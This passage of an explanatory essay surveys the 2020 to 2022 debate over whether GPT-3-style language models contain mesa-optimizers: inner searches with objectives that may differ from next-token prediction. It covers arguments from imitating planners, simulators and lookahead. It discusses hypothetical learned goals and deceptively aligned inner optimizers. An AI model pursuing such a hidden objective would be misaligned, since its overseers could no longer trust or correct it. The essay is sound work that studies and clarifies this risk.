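# Would pretrained language models contain mesa-optimizers? The arguments of 2020 to 2022

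## What a mesa-optimizer is and why GPT-3 raised the question

Training a neural network is a search for settings that work well. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term and raised the concern that this inner search might optimize for something other than what the training rewarded. In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where researchers debate AI safety, then began to argue over whether a network trained only to predict the next word might contain such a search. Much of the dispute depends on how that training works.

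### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. In a single run through its layers, called a forward pass, it uses the tokens so far to produce a probability for every possible next token. The network's weights, or parameters, are adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. A pretrained language model's weights have been trained only to predict the next token. Any training for helpfulness or for particular tasks comes later.

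Training uses text that already exists. At each position it compares the network's probabilities with the token the author actually wrote, and it assigns a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes this test prompt: "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ___." The missing word is "Bob". Suppose a half-trained network gives "Bob" a probability of 0.20. The loss is then −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. It doesn't depend on how the network divides the other 0.80 among "Alice", "yesterday" and the rest of the vocabulary. The loss would be 4.61 if the network gave "Bob" a probability of only 0.01, and zero if it gave "Bob" a probability of 1.

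Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how a tiny increase would change the loss, and it moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss/∂weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the adjusted network assigns "Bob" a probability of 0.25, the loss on this example falls to 1.39. In practice, each update averages over many tokens. The largest GPT-3 was trained with a batch size of 3.2 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00006. Training covered 300 billion tokens in total, or about 100,000 updates.

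Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, an older collection of English text, where the previous record was 35.8. These correspond to average losses of about 3.02 and 3.58. Even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because human text is never fully predictable.

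During this training, the network's own predictions never enter the text. Whichever token it favoured at one position, it predicts the next one from the author's actual words. Generating new text is a separate procedure, in which a program picks a token from the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The loss therefore gives no direct reward to a prediction for making later ones easier. It depends only on the probabilities the forward pass outputs, not on the kind of computation that produced them.

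### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies or similar) for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent, which they call the base optimizer, fits this definition because it searches through settings of the weights for those with a low loss. If the network it produces also fits the definition, that network is a mesa-optimizer. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network's own search selects among its options. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

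By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works internally, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't compare alternatives, though the person who designed it is one. Hubinger discussed a less obvious case on the podcast AXRP (2021): OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It looks as if it is trying to win, but he guessed that it has no very coherent objective inside and consists mostly of heuristics, learned rules that map a kind of situation to a good response without comparing alternatives. The paper also clarifies that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, when the algorithm it implements is a search, and not to a small agent somewhere inside it.

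Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, so it might seem natural to define mesa-optimizers by their behaviour rather than their internals. Hubinger replied that two networks can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. The paper's example is an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in these mazes, so the training record alone doesn't show which objective the agent learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

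The 2019 paper concedes that it would be difficult to tell whether a given model meets this definition, because so little is known about what networks compute. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), the researcher Abram Demski called a definition restricted to explicit search less useful than a broader one.

### The analogy with evolution, and where it gives out

The standard illustration is natural selection, which favours organisms that pass on their genes and so acts roughly as a base optimizer with genetic fitness as its objective. Most organisms, such as plants, follow fixed heuristics, but human brains also search. People compare plans and pick one, but they judge the plans by things such as food, comfort and company, and hardly anyone considers the future frequency of their genes. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a popular explanation of the idea,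 uses the example of the sex drive. Wanting sex was a reliable proxy for reproducing before contraception but is now a poor one, and understanding why the drive exists does not turn it into a wish for children.

Evolution is a decent existence proof that a process selecting for one thing can produce searchers that pursue another. It is much weaker evidence about how often that happens, or about neural networks in particular. Hubinger and colleagues write that they do not expect the analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny". They note that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. The DNA bottleneck creates pressure towards a compact design, which may favour search.

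The bottleneck also matters for goals. Early humans could not learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so a human who cared about genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of fitness, whereas hunger needs very little specification. A language model differs because its loss depends on how well it predicts the text it reads.

Hubinger repeated the caution on AXRP, saying that "humans are not machine learning models" and are a relatively non-central example of mesa-optimization. Pope (2023) raised another difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against a separate inference, that evolution gives reason to expect sudden jumps in AI capability. Animals learn a great deal within their lifetimes, but that learning disappears when the generation dies, and selection shifts the balance of traits only slightly. In a neural network, the results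 of training accumulate in one set of weights.

### Three claims inside one question

"Is GPT-3 a mesa-optimizer?" sounds like a single question. The debate often ran together three claims that could be true or false separately.

One claim is that the network searches internally, meaning that somewhere in the forward pass it generates several candidate continuations, plans or answers and compares them. A network might do this only on a very narrow set of tasks. For example, one trained on thousands of chess games could compare a few replies before predicting Black's next move, but not search at all when predicting the next line of a recipe.

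A further claim is that the search is general, so that the same machinery works on chess, recipes and any other problem the text presents. On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger about a human version of this. If someone plans the coming year, decides to play go, and then plans moves on the board, is the go player a second optimizer inside the first? Hubinger thought not, because someone who reuses the same planning machinery is one optimizer that aims at different things at different times. A language model with a general search might likewise take its objective from the text each time, such as White's victory on one line of text and Black's on the next.

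Most of the alarm is about the claim that the search serves a goal of its own, meaning a mesa-objective that persists from one text to another and differs from accurate prediction. Internal search does not imply such a goal, even when the search is general. Under the 2019 definition, any search involves some objective, because candidates must be compared by some standard, but that standard may simply be "likely to come next". Hubinger and colleagues assume in a footnote that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They consider this assumption reasonable but add that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. They were particularly concerned with objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world, beyond narrow tasks such as comparing chess moves.

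Internal search, generality and an independent goal are separate properties, so strong evidence of one may be weak evidence of the others. An experiment showing that a network compares chess moves would be strong evidence of internal search, weak evidence of generality, and almost no evidence of an independent goal. Similarly, a proof that a model has no goal of its own would leave open whether it plans.

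### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. Filtered web pages made up about 60 per cent of GPT-3's training mix; the rest was a second, more selective web collection, books and English Wikipedia. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about such models, GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 from 570. The two were otherwise much alike in design, and the workshop's participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from scale. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern recalled that most observers, himself included, had expected the returns from size to diminish.

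The new abilities were unusual, and relevant to mesa-optimization, because they required no further training. Until then, getting a language model to do a task well usually meant training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt, as an instruction, a few worked examples, or both. With only this prompt, the model could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an invented word correctly after one definition.

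One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2 per cent right with no examples in the prompt, 72.5 per cent with one, and 86.4 per cent with several laid out as fill-in-the-blank sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The examples apparently let the network infer that the answer should be exactly one word, which an ordinary passage does not indicate. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent. On many tasks, larger models benefited more from examples, though even the largest did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

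Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning and describe it as a loop within a loop. In the outer loop, gradient descent builds up skills during training on text. The inner loop adapts those skills to the task at hand "within the forward-pass upon each sequence", without changing any weights. This resembled the mesa-optimization described in the 2019 paper, because a base optimizer had produced a network that seemed to keep improving its answers by itself. The resemblance doesn't show that GPT-3 contained a mesa-optimizer, since a network can adapt without searching. Brown and colleagues also explicitly left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from scratch or recognised ones it had seen in training.

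Still, the worry now applied to an actual system. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) had stated that current systems certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. It predicted them mainly in more advanced systems and drew most of its examples from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. GPT-3 took no actions in training and received no rewards, yet it met several of the conditions the paper listed as favourable to mesa-optimization. Its training data were extremely varied, its capacity was large, and its text came from humans, who plan. The paper also argued that search is a compact way to store complicated behaviour. At least one condition counted against mesa-optimization in GPT-3. Search takes time, so the paper argued that limits on computing time would discourage it, and GPT-3 had the same 96 layers for every token, however hard the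 token was to predict.

When asked on the AXRP podcast in February 2021 how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger answered, "I have no idea", and guessed that most networks at the time were not.

### The main posts, July 2020 to December 2022

Two topic indexes, LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* and LessWrong's *GPT*, date the main posts as follows. Some of the authors write under pseudonyms.

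- 23 July 2020: Steven Byrnes, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*
- 26 July 2020: orthonormal, *Developmental Stages of GPTs*
- 28 July 2020: Matthew Barnett, *What specific dangers arise when asking GPT-N to write an Alignment Forum post?*
- 12 August 2020: Adam Scholl, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning algorithms*
- 18 August 2020: Abram Demski, *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*
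- 31 August 2020: nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*
- 19 September 2020: John Maxwell, *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this*
- 20 April 2021: Abram Demski, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*
- 2 June 2021: leogao, *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*
- 28 March 2022: leogao, *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*
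- 23 April 2022: leogao, *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers*
- 13 August 2022: Ivan Vendrov, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*
- 2 September 2022: janus, *Simulators*
- 28 November 2022: *Searching for Search*
- 5 December 2022: *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*
- 6 December 2022: orthonormal, *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*

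## The argument that predicting people who plan requires planning

The simplest case for expecting search inside a language model starts from the people who wrote its training text. It runs as follows:

1. People wrote most of the text in pursuit of some aim, such as winning an argument, finishing a story or getting their money back.
2. What they wrote next depended on that aim, so a network can't predict it well without tracking the aim.
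3. Past a certain accuracy, tracking an author's aim means working out how to achieve it, which is planning.
4. Training keeps pushing the network towards greater accuracy.
5. So a network that trains for long enough, on enough text, will plan.

Two early versions of the argument appeared together in July 2020. In "Developmental Stages of GPTs", orthonormal proposed that networks of the same design pass through something like developmental stages as they grow. A moderate number of further stages might then be enough for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, without any new structure. Part of the evidence came from fiction the models had written. GPT-2 lost track of its plots, whereas GPT-3 could follow a plot but couldn't plan a satisfying ending. orthonormal would have been "somewhat surprised" if GPT-4 had the same problem. This prediction extrapolated from two models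 and didn't explain what would produce the planning. In a comment under the post, Gwern answered that a network that imitates a planning author well enough amounts to a planning author itself.

Whether predicting people who plan requires planning depends heavily on what counts as predicting them "well enough". Memory alone can't produce good imitation. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, GPT-3 could receive around 10^9600 different full-length prompts, far more than it could store answers to, so it has to handle text it has never seen. But there are many methods between looking up stored answers and searching, and many of them are learned heuristics.

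Splitting the prediction into two parts shows where planning would come in:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(aim | text) × p(next token | aim, text)

The sum runs over the aims the author might have. In each term, the first factor is a guess at how likely the author is to have that aim, and the second is a guess at what someone with that aim would write. Suppose a letter complains about a leaking kettle and continues, "I would like a ___". The network assigns a 70 per cent probability to the writer wanting money back and 30 per cent to the writer wanting a new kettle. If the probability that "refund" comes next is 0.8 for a writer who wants money back and 0.02 for one who wants a new kettle, the overall probability of "refund" is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.57.

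Filling in those numbers requires no planning, because letters of complaint are common and the statistics of past letters supply every number. The network tracks an aim, as step 2 requires, but step 3 fails. Supporting step 3 would take text in which the route from the aim to the next token is new each time and someone has to work it out.

### Chess problems

John Maxwell gave an example of such text in September 2020. A training corpus might include chess problems that describe a position, state a task such as "black to move and win in 6 turns even with best play by white", and then give the solution, which the network has to predict. A network with some ability to look ahead could search for a line in which Black wins even if White defends well. Training would reward this ability because it would improve the network's predictions of the solutions. Maxwell called this "spontaneous internal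 planning" and worried that a network might go on to use the same ability in unexpected contexts.

This is a much better example than the kettle. The problem states the aim, so the only difficulty is finding the move that achieves it. The composer's personality hardly matters, because a sound problem has the same solution whoever sets it. Suppose one network has learned what solutions usually look like and narrows Black's first move to ten candidates, giving each 10 per cent. Its loss on that move is ln 10, or 2.30. If a second network calculates the solution and gives the right move 95 per cent, its loss is 0.05.

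Still, not every chess problem requires calculation. Famous problems appear online many times with their solutions attached, and many short ones end in standard checkmates that a network could learn to recognise. The problems that do require calculation are new and deep, and a network could not search those exhaustively. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves. A win in six turns takes six moves by Black and five replies by White, which gives about 30^11 possible lines, or nearly 2 × 10^16. One forward pass of GPT-3 performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations, which is too few by a factor of 50,000 even if checking a line took only one operation. At most, a network could examine a few lines that its heuristics picked out as promising, roughly as strong human players do.

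The model could also get the answer wrong. Training doesn't guarantee success on any particular kind of text, and chess problems are a tiny part of the web. If one token in a million is the first move of a new problem, then lowering the loss on each of those tokens by 2.25 reduces an average loss of around 3 by about 0.000002. So the incentive Maxwell described is real but very weak, unless the machinery that solves chess problems also helps with other text.

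For the same reason, evidence from dedicated chess programs only partly carries over to language models. In *38.3*, an episode of AXRP, Filan (2024) interviewed the researcher Erik Jenner about his work on look-ahead inside chess-playing neural networks. Look-ahead in such a network would show that a forward pass can do this kind of planning. But a chess network improves its score only by getting better at chess, whereas a text predictor can usually improve its score more by getting better at other things.

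### The "fully general argument"

A broader argument, which doesn't depend on any special kind of text, came up in the thread that Matthew Barnett started in July 2020. Barnett asked readers to imagine a future "GPT-N" that wrote blog posts at least as well as a team of human experts. Researchers could give it the opening of a post on how to inspect the reasoning of large models and let it write the rest. He asked what specifically might go wrong.

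The machine-learning researcher David Krueger answered that the most obvious risk was that GPT-N would be running a superintelligent mesa-optimizer that understood its situation. He didn't think this very likely for the next few models, or possibly ever, because the training rewards only the immediate prediction. When a commenter asked what the mesa-optimizer's objective might be, Krueger said he had no idea and didn't think it mattered much, because the important point was that the network was doing something like search or planning. Put simply, he reasoned that language is so hard to master without agent-like machinery that we should assume any network that masters it has that machinery.

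Krueger called this a "fully general argument" for expecting mesa-optimization wherever a relatively weak learning algorithm succeeds at a relatively hard task. Gradient descent is weak in this sense because it has no understanding of chess or plots. If a task has too many possible answers for the network to store, gradient descent has to find a network that can compute the answers.

He added that it was very unclear how much weight the argument deserved, in general or in any specific context. That doubt is reasonable, because a network can work out answers without searching for them, just as long addition gives the right result for sums nobody has seen before without comparing alternatives. Also, a network's success is evidence of agent-like machinery only to the extent that other machinery would have failed. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a network searches, and thinks it would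 master language with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.6 if it didn't. Seeing it succeed should raise their credence in search only from 50 to 60 per cent. The argument is strong only for someone who already believes that mastering language is nearly impossible without search, and that belief was most of what was in dispute.

Krueger thought the argument didn't depend much on the choice of task or learning algorithm. If so, it applies just as well to a network that predicts the weather, and it doesn't rely on the fact that human text comes from people who plan, which he had used in an earlier argument.

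### From modelling a planner to being one

Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* is about training a flexible model to imitate human decisions. He argued that if the training favours simple solutions, the model should arrive at a good approximation of the process that produces those decisions, which involves planning. But the approximation won't be exact. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance into the future, and the model might learn to plan without that limit. The same reasoning applies to any source whose decisions look like long-range planning.

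This argument goes beyond step 3 because it appeals to simplicity. "Do whatever best achieves X" is a much shorter rule than a list of what a person would do in every situation. The rule also leaves out human limitations, and Krueger explained in a later comment that he was worried about superhuman planning because it is presumably simpler than human planning. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, call this the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument" and reject it as a reason to expect human extinction.

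Krueger also listed reasons for doubt. One is that the human may know things the imitator doesn't, in which case the imitator's best solution may look very different. Language models are normally in this situation. A novelist who has decided who the murderer is plans each chapter around that decision, but a network that has read three chapters has to work out what the novelist decided, which is closer to inference than to planning.

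Even when a network has the same information as the planner it is predicting, it could make the prediction in several ways. Suppose it has to predict White's next move from the record of a chess game. White is a beginner who can capture an undefended pawn and hasn't noticed that Black threatens checkmate.

The model might predict the move by association. If it has learned that beginners usually take the pawn in this sort of position, it can predict that White will take the pawn without comparing moves or representing the checkmate.

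Alternatively, the network might run a model of the author's search. It would go through the three or four moves a beginner would consider, look one move ahead, miss the threat, and settle on the pawn. The network would then contain a search, but one with the beginner's depth and blind spots.

The model might instead have a single general search that it runs on whatever goal the author seems to have. Here the goal is "White wins", and the search finds the move that stops the checkmate. The model then has to lower that move's probability, because this player won't see it.

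All three designs can give the same probabilities for this move, so good predictions of planners are weak evidence about which design a network uses. In a position unlike anything in training, however, association should do badly, while a model of the beginner should keep playing like a beginner. A general search would leave traces of the best move inside the network even when the network correctly predicts a blunder, and mostly the same machinery would be active when the text was a recipe or a legal brief.

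Gwern's step from imitating to being is most plausible for the model of the author's search. Search is like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs, and unlike rain, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A network that stepped through the beginner's comparisons one by one would really be comparing moves. It is less clear whether this would make the network a mesa-optimizer, because the term doesn't cover a small agent somewhere inside a network. The general search is a much clearer case of mesa-optimization.

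But predicting what someone will do rarely requires going through their reasoning step by step. If a grandmaster's opponent takes her queen and she can take his in return, almost anyone can predict her next move. An author may also spend a week on a paragraph, while GPT-3 has only 96 layers in which to predict each token of it, so it can't repeat all of the author's reasoning. For carefully planned text, any model of the author's search has to be much shorter than the original, and a short enough search is hard to tell from a heuristic. The imitation argument therefore gives some reason to expect fragments of search where the text is new and the reasoning is short, as in a brief chess problem, but much less reason to expect a complete planner.

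### Characters that plan inside a predictor that doesn't

In September 2022 the post "Simulators", by the pseudonymous author janus, offered a way to accept much of the imitation argument without its most worrying conclusion. As Astral Codex Ten explains, earlier writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT is a simulator rather than any of these, and that the characters and processes in its text are simulacra.

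janus's comparison was with physics. The laws of physics, given a starting state, determine what happens next. They will carry forward a person with a plan, another person with the opposite plan, or a rock, and it would be a mistake to attribute either person's goals to the laws. A language model likewise applies one learned rule to whatever prompt it receives. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, give a pair of examples. Asked to describe a quiet forest with a stream, a model produces text in which nobody wants anything. Asked for a persuasive speech on recycling, it produces a speaker who is trying to get an audience to act.

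They also set out two claims behind this view. The simulator hypothesis is that a model whose objective is to predict text will simulate the processes that caused the text, if training optimizes the model strongly enough. The prediction orthogonality hypothesis, which they take from janus, is that such a model can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill in pursuing it. The model's objective differs from a character's. For example, a story's hero would be better off without enemies, but stories usually have them, so an accurate model predicts that enemies will turn up.

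Chess is an even clearer example, because a network predicting the record of a game has to predict both players' moves in turn. It can't be trying to win for both players, and its training loss doesn't reward favoring either one. This is a strong argument against the idea that a network takes on an author's goal merely by predicting the author well. It doesn't rule out a search with some other objective, such as accurate prediction.

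"Simulators" is much less informative about whether the network searches. The causes of a text include its author's planning, so a model that fully simulated those causes would carry out the planning somewhere. The view therefore attributes the goal to the character instead of the network, but the network would still do the search. All three designs for predicting the beginner's move would also look like simulation from the outside, since each produces characters who pursue their own aims. And the simulator hypothesis applies only to a model that training has optimized "sufficiently strongly", but it doesn't specify how strongly that is or what a weaker model does instead.

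The terminology can also mislead, because Bereska and Gavves describe mesa-optimization partly in terms of the goals of simulated characters. Under the 2019 definition, writing a scheming character doesn't make a network a mesa-optimizer, just as it doesn't make a novelist a schemer. Bereska and Gavves do think a powerful enough simulated agent could be dangerous, but that is a separate matter from what the network as a whole is optimizing.

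### Predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued that predicting a text can take far more intelligence than writing it. He was arguing against the idea, suggested by the words "imitator" and "simulator", that such a system is roughly as capable as what it copies.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. An author can make an entry by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. But the product comes first on the page, so a network that reads "8,633" has to find the factors to predict what comes next, which could mean trying up to 24 primes. If the primes have several hundred digits, the author can still multiply them easily, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that the network has no hope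 of factoring the product. Another example is human error. People make mistakes without any effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing that person extremely well. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs face a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

The page of primes is a problem for the imitation argument because its author didn't plan or search, yet the predictor would have to. In the letter about the kettle, the writer had an aim, but the predictor could manage without planning. Whether the predictor has to plan or search seems to depend on whether the text puts a result before the steps that led to it, not on whether its author was a planner.

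A commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game but no computer games. The model, titotal argued, would focus on modelling the psychology of someone like Magnus Carlsen, and Stockfish, a leading chess program, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome first. If game records named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor should play at a superhuman level after the heading "This is a game which white wins".

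Bayes' rule shows how far such a heading would help:

p(move | White wins) = p(move) × p(White wins | move) / p(White wins)

Suppose that in some position humans playing White choose move A 80 per cent of the time and win 40 per cent of those games. They choose the better move, B, the other 20 per cent of the time and win 70 per cent of those games. White then wins 46 per cent of the games overall, and B accounts for 0.14/0.46 of those wins, or about 30 per cent. So a heading that records a White win raises the probability of B from 20 to 30 per cent, and A is still more likely. An accurate predictor would play better than the average human here, but not obviously better than the best humans.

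The chess problem is different because of the phrase "even with best play by white". Only the correct move guarantees the win, so the formula puts all the probability on that move, even if humans would rarely find it. But to use the formula, the network needs some estimate of who wins after each move, which it can get by looking ahead or by having learned which kinds of positions are good.

titotal replied that this still ignored efficiency, since Stockfish was already far beyond the best humans while GPT, with the same amount of computation, still made illegal moves. That was an observation about the models of early 2023 and is a poor guide to what the loss function allows. But titotal's broader point stands. A network with limited capacity gets credit for predicting human moves, and it may have better uses for that capacity than finding moves no human would play.

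Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made the same objection more generally. He agreed that predicting internet text has no ceiling at human level, but argued that what a loss function would reward reveals very little about what a system will learn. Wanting to predict the lottery, for example, doesn't make someone able to do it. Both brains and language models have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce prediction error most. Applying this to Yudkowsky's example of human error, Kulveit argued that random mistakes aren't worth trying to predict, and that the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to emulate the process that led to them. That would make the network think more like a human.

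Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a related point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained player wins a third of the time, it is just guessing, and that difficulty is irrelevant. Language models are also far from perfect prediction, and Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than matching humans at what humans do. This is a good reply to any argument that goes straight from "perfect prediction would require planning" to "this model plans".

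### In order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that, in the limit, it would become much smarter than a human. But he asked whether a model would do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say or by predicting what a human would say, which the loss function doesn't determine.

Christiano's example was a news story. One can ask a model to predict how the story turns out, or to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about how it will turn out. If the second method gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning steps. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. Models have a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories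 that people lack, but imitating human reasoning seemed to him the most useful approach for most economically valuable tasks.

This distinction matters for mesa-optimization because it affects where the planning happens. If the model plans by predicting, the options and comparisons can appear in the text itself. A model might write that Black could check with the queen, that White would then block, and that the rook is therefore better. This search is spread over dozens of tokens that people can read, and each forward pass only has to supply a plausible next step. If the model plans in order to predict, it has to compare the options inside the forward pass, before any word appears. The 2020 writers were arguing about this internal search.

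A network might plan in order to predict even when no author's aims are involved. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct an argument of this kind from something Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In this argument, predicting very well sometimes requires deciding what to attend to and think about, and those decisions have to serve the goal of predicting accurately. If so, even a network that predicted rainfall might plan its own thinking. Cohen and Hutter dispute the later steps, in which the planner tries to take control of humanity. But the opening steps are also doubtful for a network like GPT-3, which has some control over which information it uses and very little over how long it thinks.

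Christiano wrote that in the limit of perfect prediction, the model would certainly be smart in order to predict, and copying human steps would gain it almost nothing. He expected AI to transform the world well before it approached that limit, so he regarded the balance between the two as an empirical question. The news-story comparison would need care as a test, because a model that writes out its reasoning gets both human steps to copy and many more forward passes before it has to answer, and either could improve its answer.

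## The argument that looking ahead improves next-word prediction

John Maxwell's September 2020 post, "Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this", used the chess problems as a side example, but its main argument was about ordinary text. Programmers already ran a simple search on language models' outputs when generating text, and Maxwell argued that training would push a network towards doing something similar inside the forward pass.

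### The cheese poem

The simplest way to generate text from a model's probabilities is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable next word. Maxwell measured the plausibility of a passage by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Greedy choice can do badly on this measure because it ignores how each choice affects the probabilities of later words. The post's example is a poem that opens "Mozzarella is white / So you can see it at night" and continues "Cheddar is". A decent model would probably favour "orange" next, which is hard to rhyme.

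Beam search avoids some of these dead ends by keeping several partial continuations at once. It can't keep them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations. At each step it extends the ones it has, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps only the most probable few. The number it keeps is called the beam width.

In the poem example, with figures invented for illustration, the plain model gives "orange" a probability of 0.3 and "marigold" 0.02. Very little rhymes with "orange", so the best next line after it has a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.03 after "marigold". Multiplying these gives 0.0003 for the "orange" couplet and 0.0006 for the "marigold" couplet. The second is twice as probable, but greedy choice would never produce it because "orange" is the more probable word.

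So far this concerns generation, which happens after training. Maxwell's next step was to suppose that the training text contains the finished poem, in which cheddar is "marigold" and the last line is "Unless you let it get too old". The network has to predict the word after "Cheddar is". Maxwell compared the plain network with an imaginary "beam search amplified" version, which works like this:

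1. It runs a beam search, using the plain network for the probabilities.
2. It counts how often each word comes first among the continuations that survive.
3. It outputs a weighted average of those frequencies and the plain network's own probabilities.

Suppose the beam width is 50, and five of the surviving continuations start with "marigold" and two with "orange". An equal mix then gives:

| Next word | Plain network | Lookahead | Equal mix |
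|---|---|---|---|
| orange | 30% | 4% | 17% |
| marigold | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| anything else | 68% | 86% | 77% |

The loss on "marigold" falls from 3.91 nats (−ln 0.02) to 2.81 nats (−ln 0.06). A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Gradient descent also raises the probability of "marigold" when it reaches this poem. Maxwell concluded that each such update shifts the weights towards "the sort of computational structure" that would predict the way the amplified version does.

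The poem shows that training would reward lookahead if the network had it, but not that this reward would produce lookahead. The loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the network computes them. The network can therefore lower its loss by memorising the poem, by learning that "orange" is a bad way to end a line of verse, or by looking ahead. Maxwell conceded in the post that it might usually be easier to learn which words rhyme easily than to look ahead.

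The poem is also just one text. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in the comments that "orange" isn't necessarily a bad guess. It would be right if the author were illustrating Maxwell's point about rhyme, and in Maxwell's own post the token after "Cheddar is" is an ellipsis. On a text that continues with "orange", the equal mix raises the loss from 1.20 to 1.77. Counting only these two words, the mix lowers the average loss if authors write "marigold" at least about half as often as "orange".

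### Why beam search might fit in a transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network in which each layer gathers information from earlier positions in the text, processes it and passes the result to the next layer. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but there are only 96 layers, so GPT-3 can't carry out a long chain of steps that depend on one another. Maxwell thought this made most optimization algorithms a poor fit. Gradient descent and simulated annealing, for instance, improve a candidate over many rounds, and each round needs the result of the last. Beam search needs only about one round per word of lookahead and can extend all its candidates at the same time.

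Maxwell also thought the structure of a transformer layer "sounds like beam search", because the layer finds data that scores highly on some criterion, computes something from it and passes the result on. The resemblance is fairly loose, since a layer picks among positions in existing text, whereas beam search needs somewhere to store words that aren't in the text yet.

The post acknowledged that the number of layers would still limit how far ahead a network could look. In the poem, "old" comes eight tokens after "marigold", counting each word and the line break as one token. Ordinary beam search would run all 96 layers for each of those tokens. A search inside a single forward pass would have only 12 layers per token, the depth of the smallest model in the GPT-3 paper, even if the network used its layers for nothing else. The rhyme also helps only at the end, so the search would have to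 keep the "marigold" lines in the beam until then without that help. Looking one or two words ahead seems feasible within 96 layers, but searching a whole line word by word does not, although a network might take a shortcut, such as picking the rhyme first.

In a comment in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, Maxwell suggested that once a system had learned to look a little way ahead, longer lookahead might be "nearby in programspace", meaning that a small change to the program would be enough. Maxwell expected this of recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, but not of GPT-3. Each layer of GPT-3 has its own weights, so gradient descent would have to learn the lookahead computation again for every further step. nostalgebraist agreed about transformers. Showing that a transformer looks two words ahead would therefore be weak evidence that it can look twenty words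 ahead.

Another commenter, who had worked on language models for about eight months, pointed to networks that learn to spend extra computation on difficult characters. The commenter thought it reasonable to give language models such "pondering" time, but thought any pondering would raise concerns about mesa-optimization.

### If the probability is already right, lookahead adds nothing

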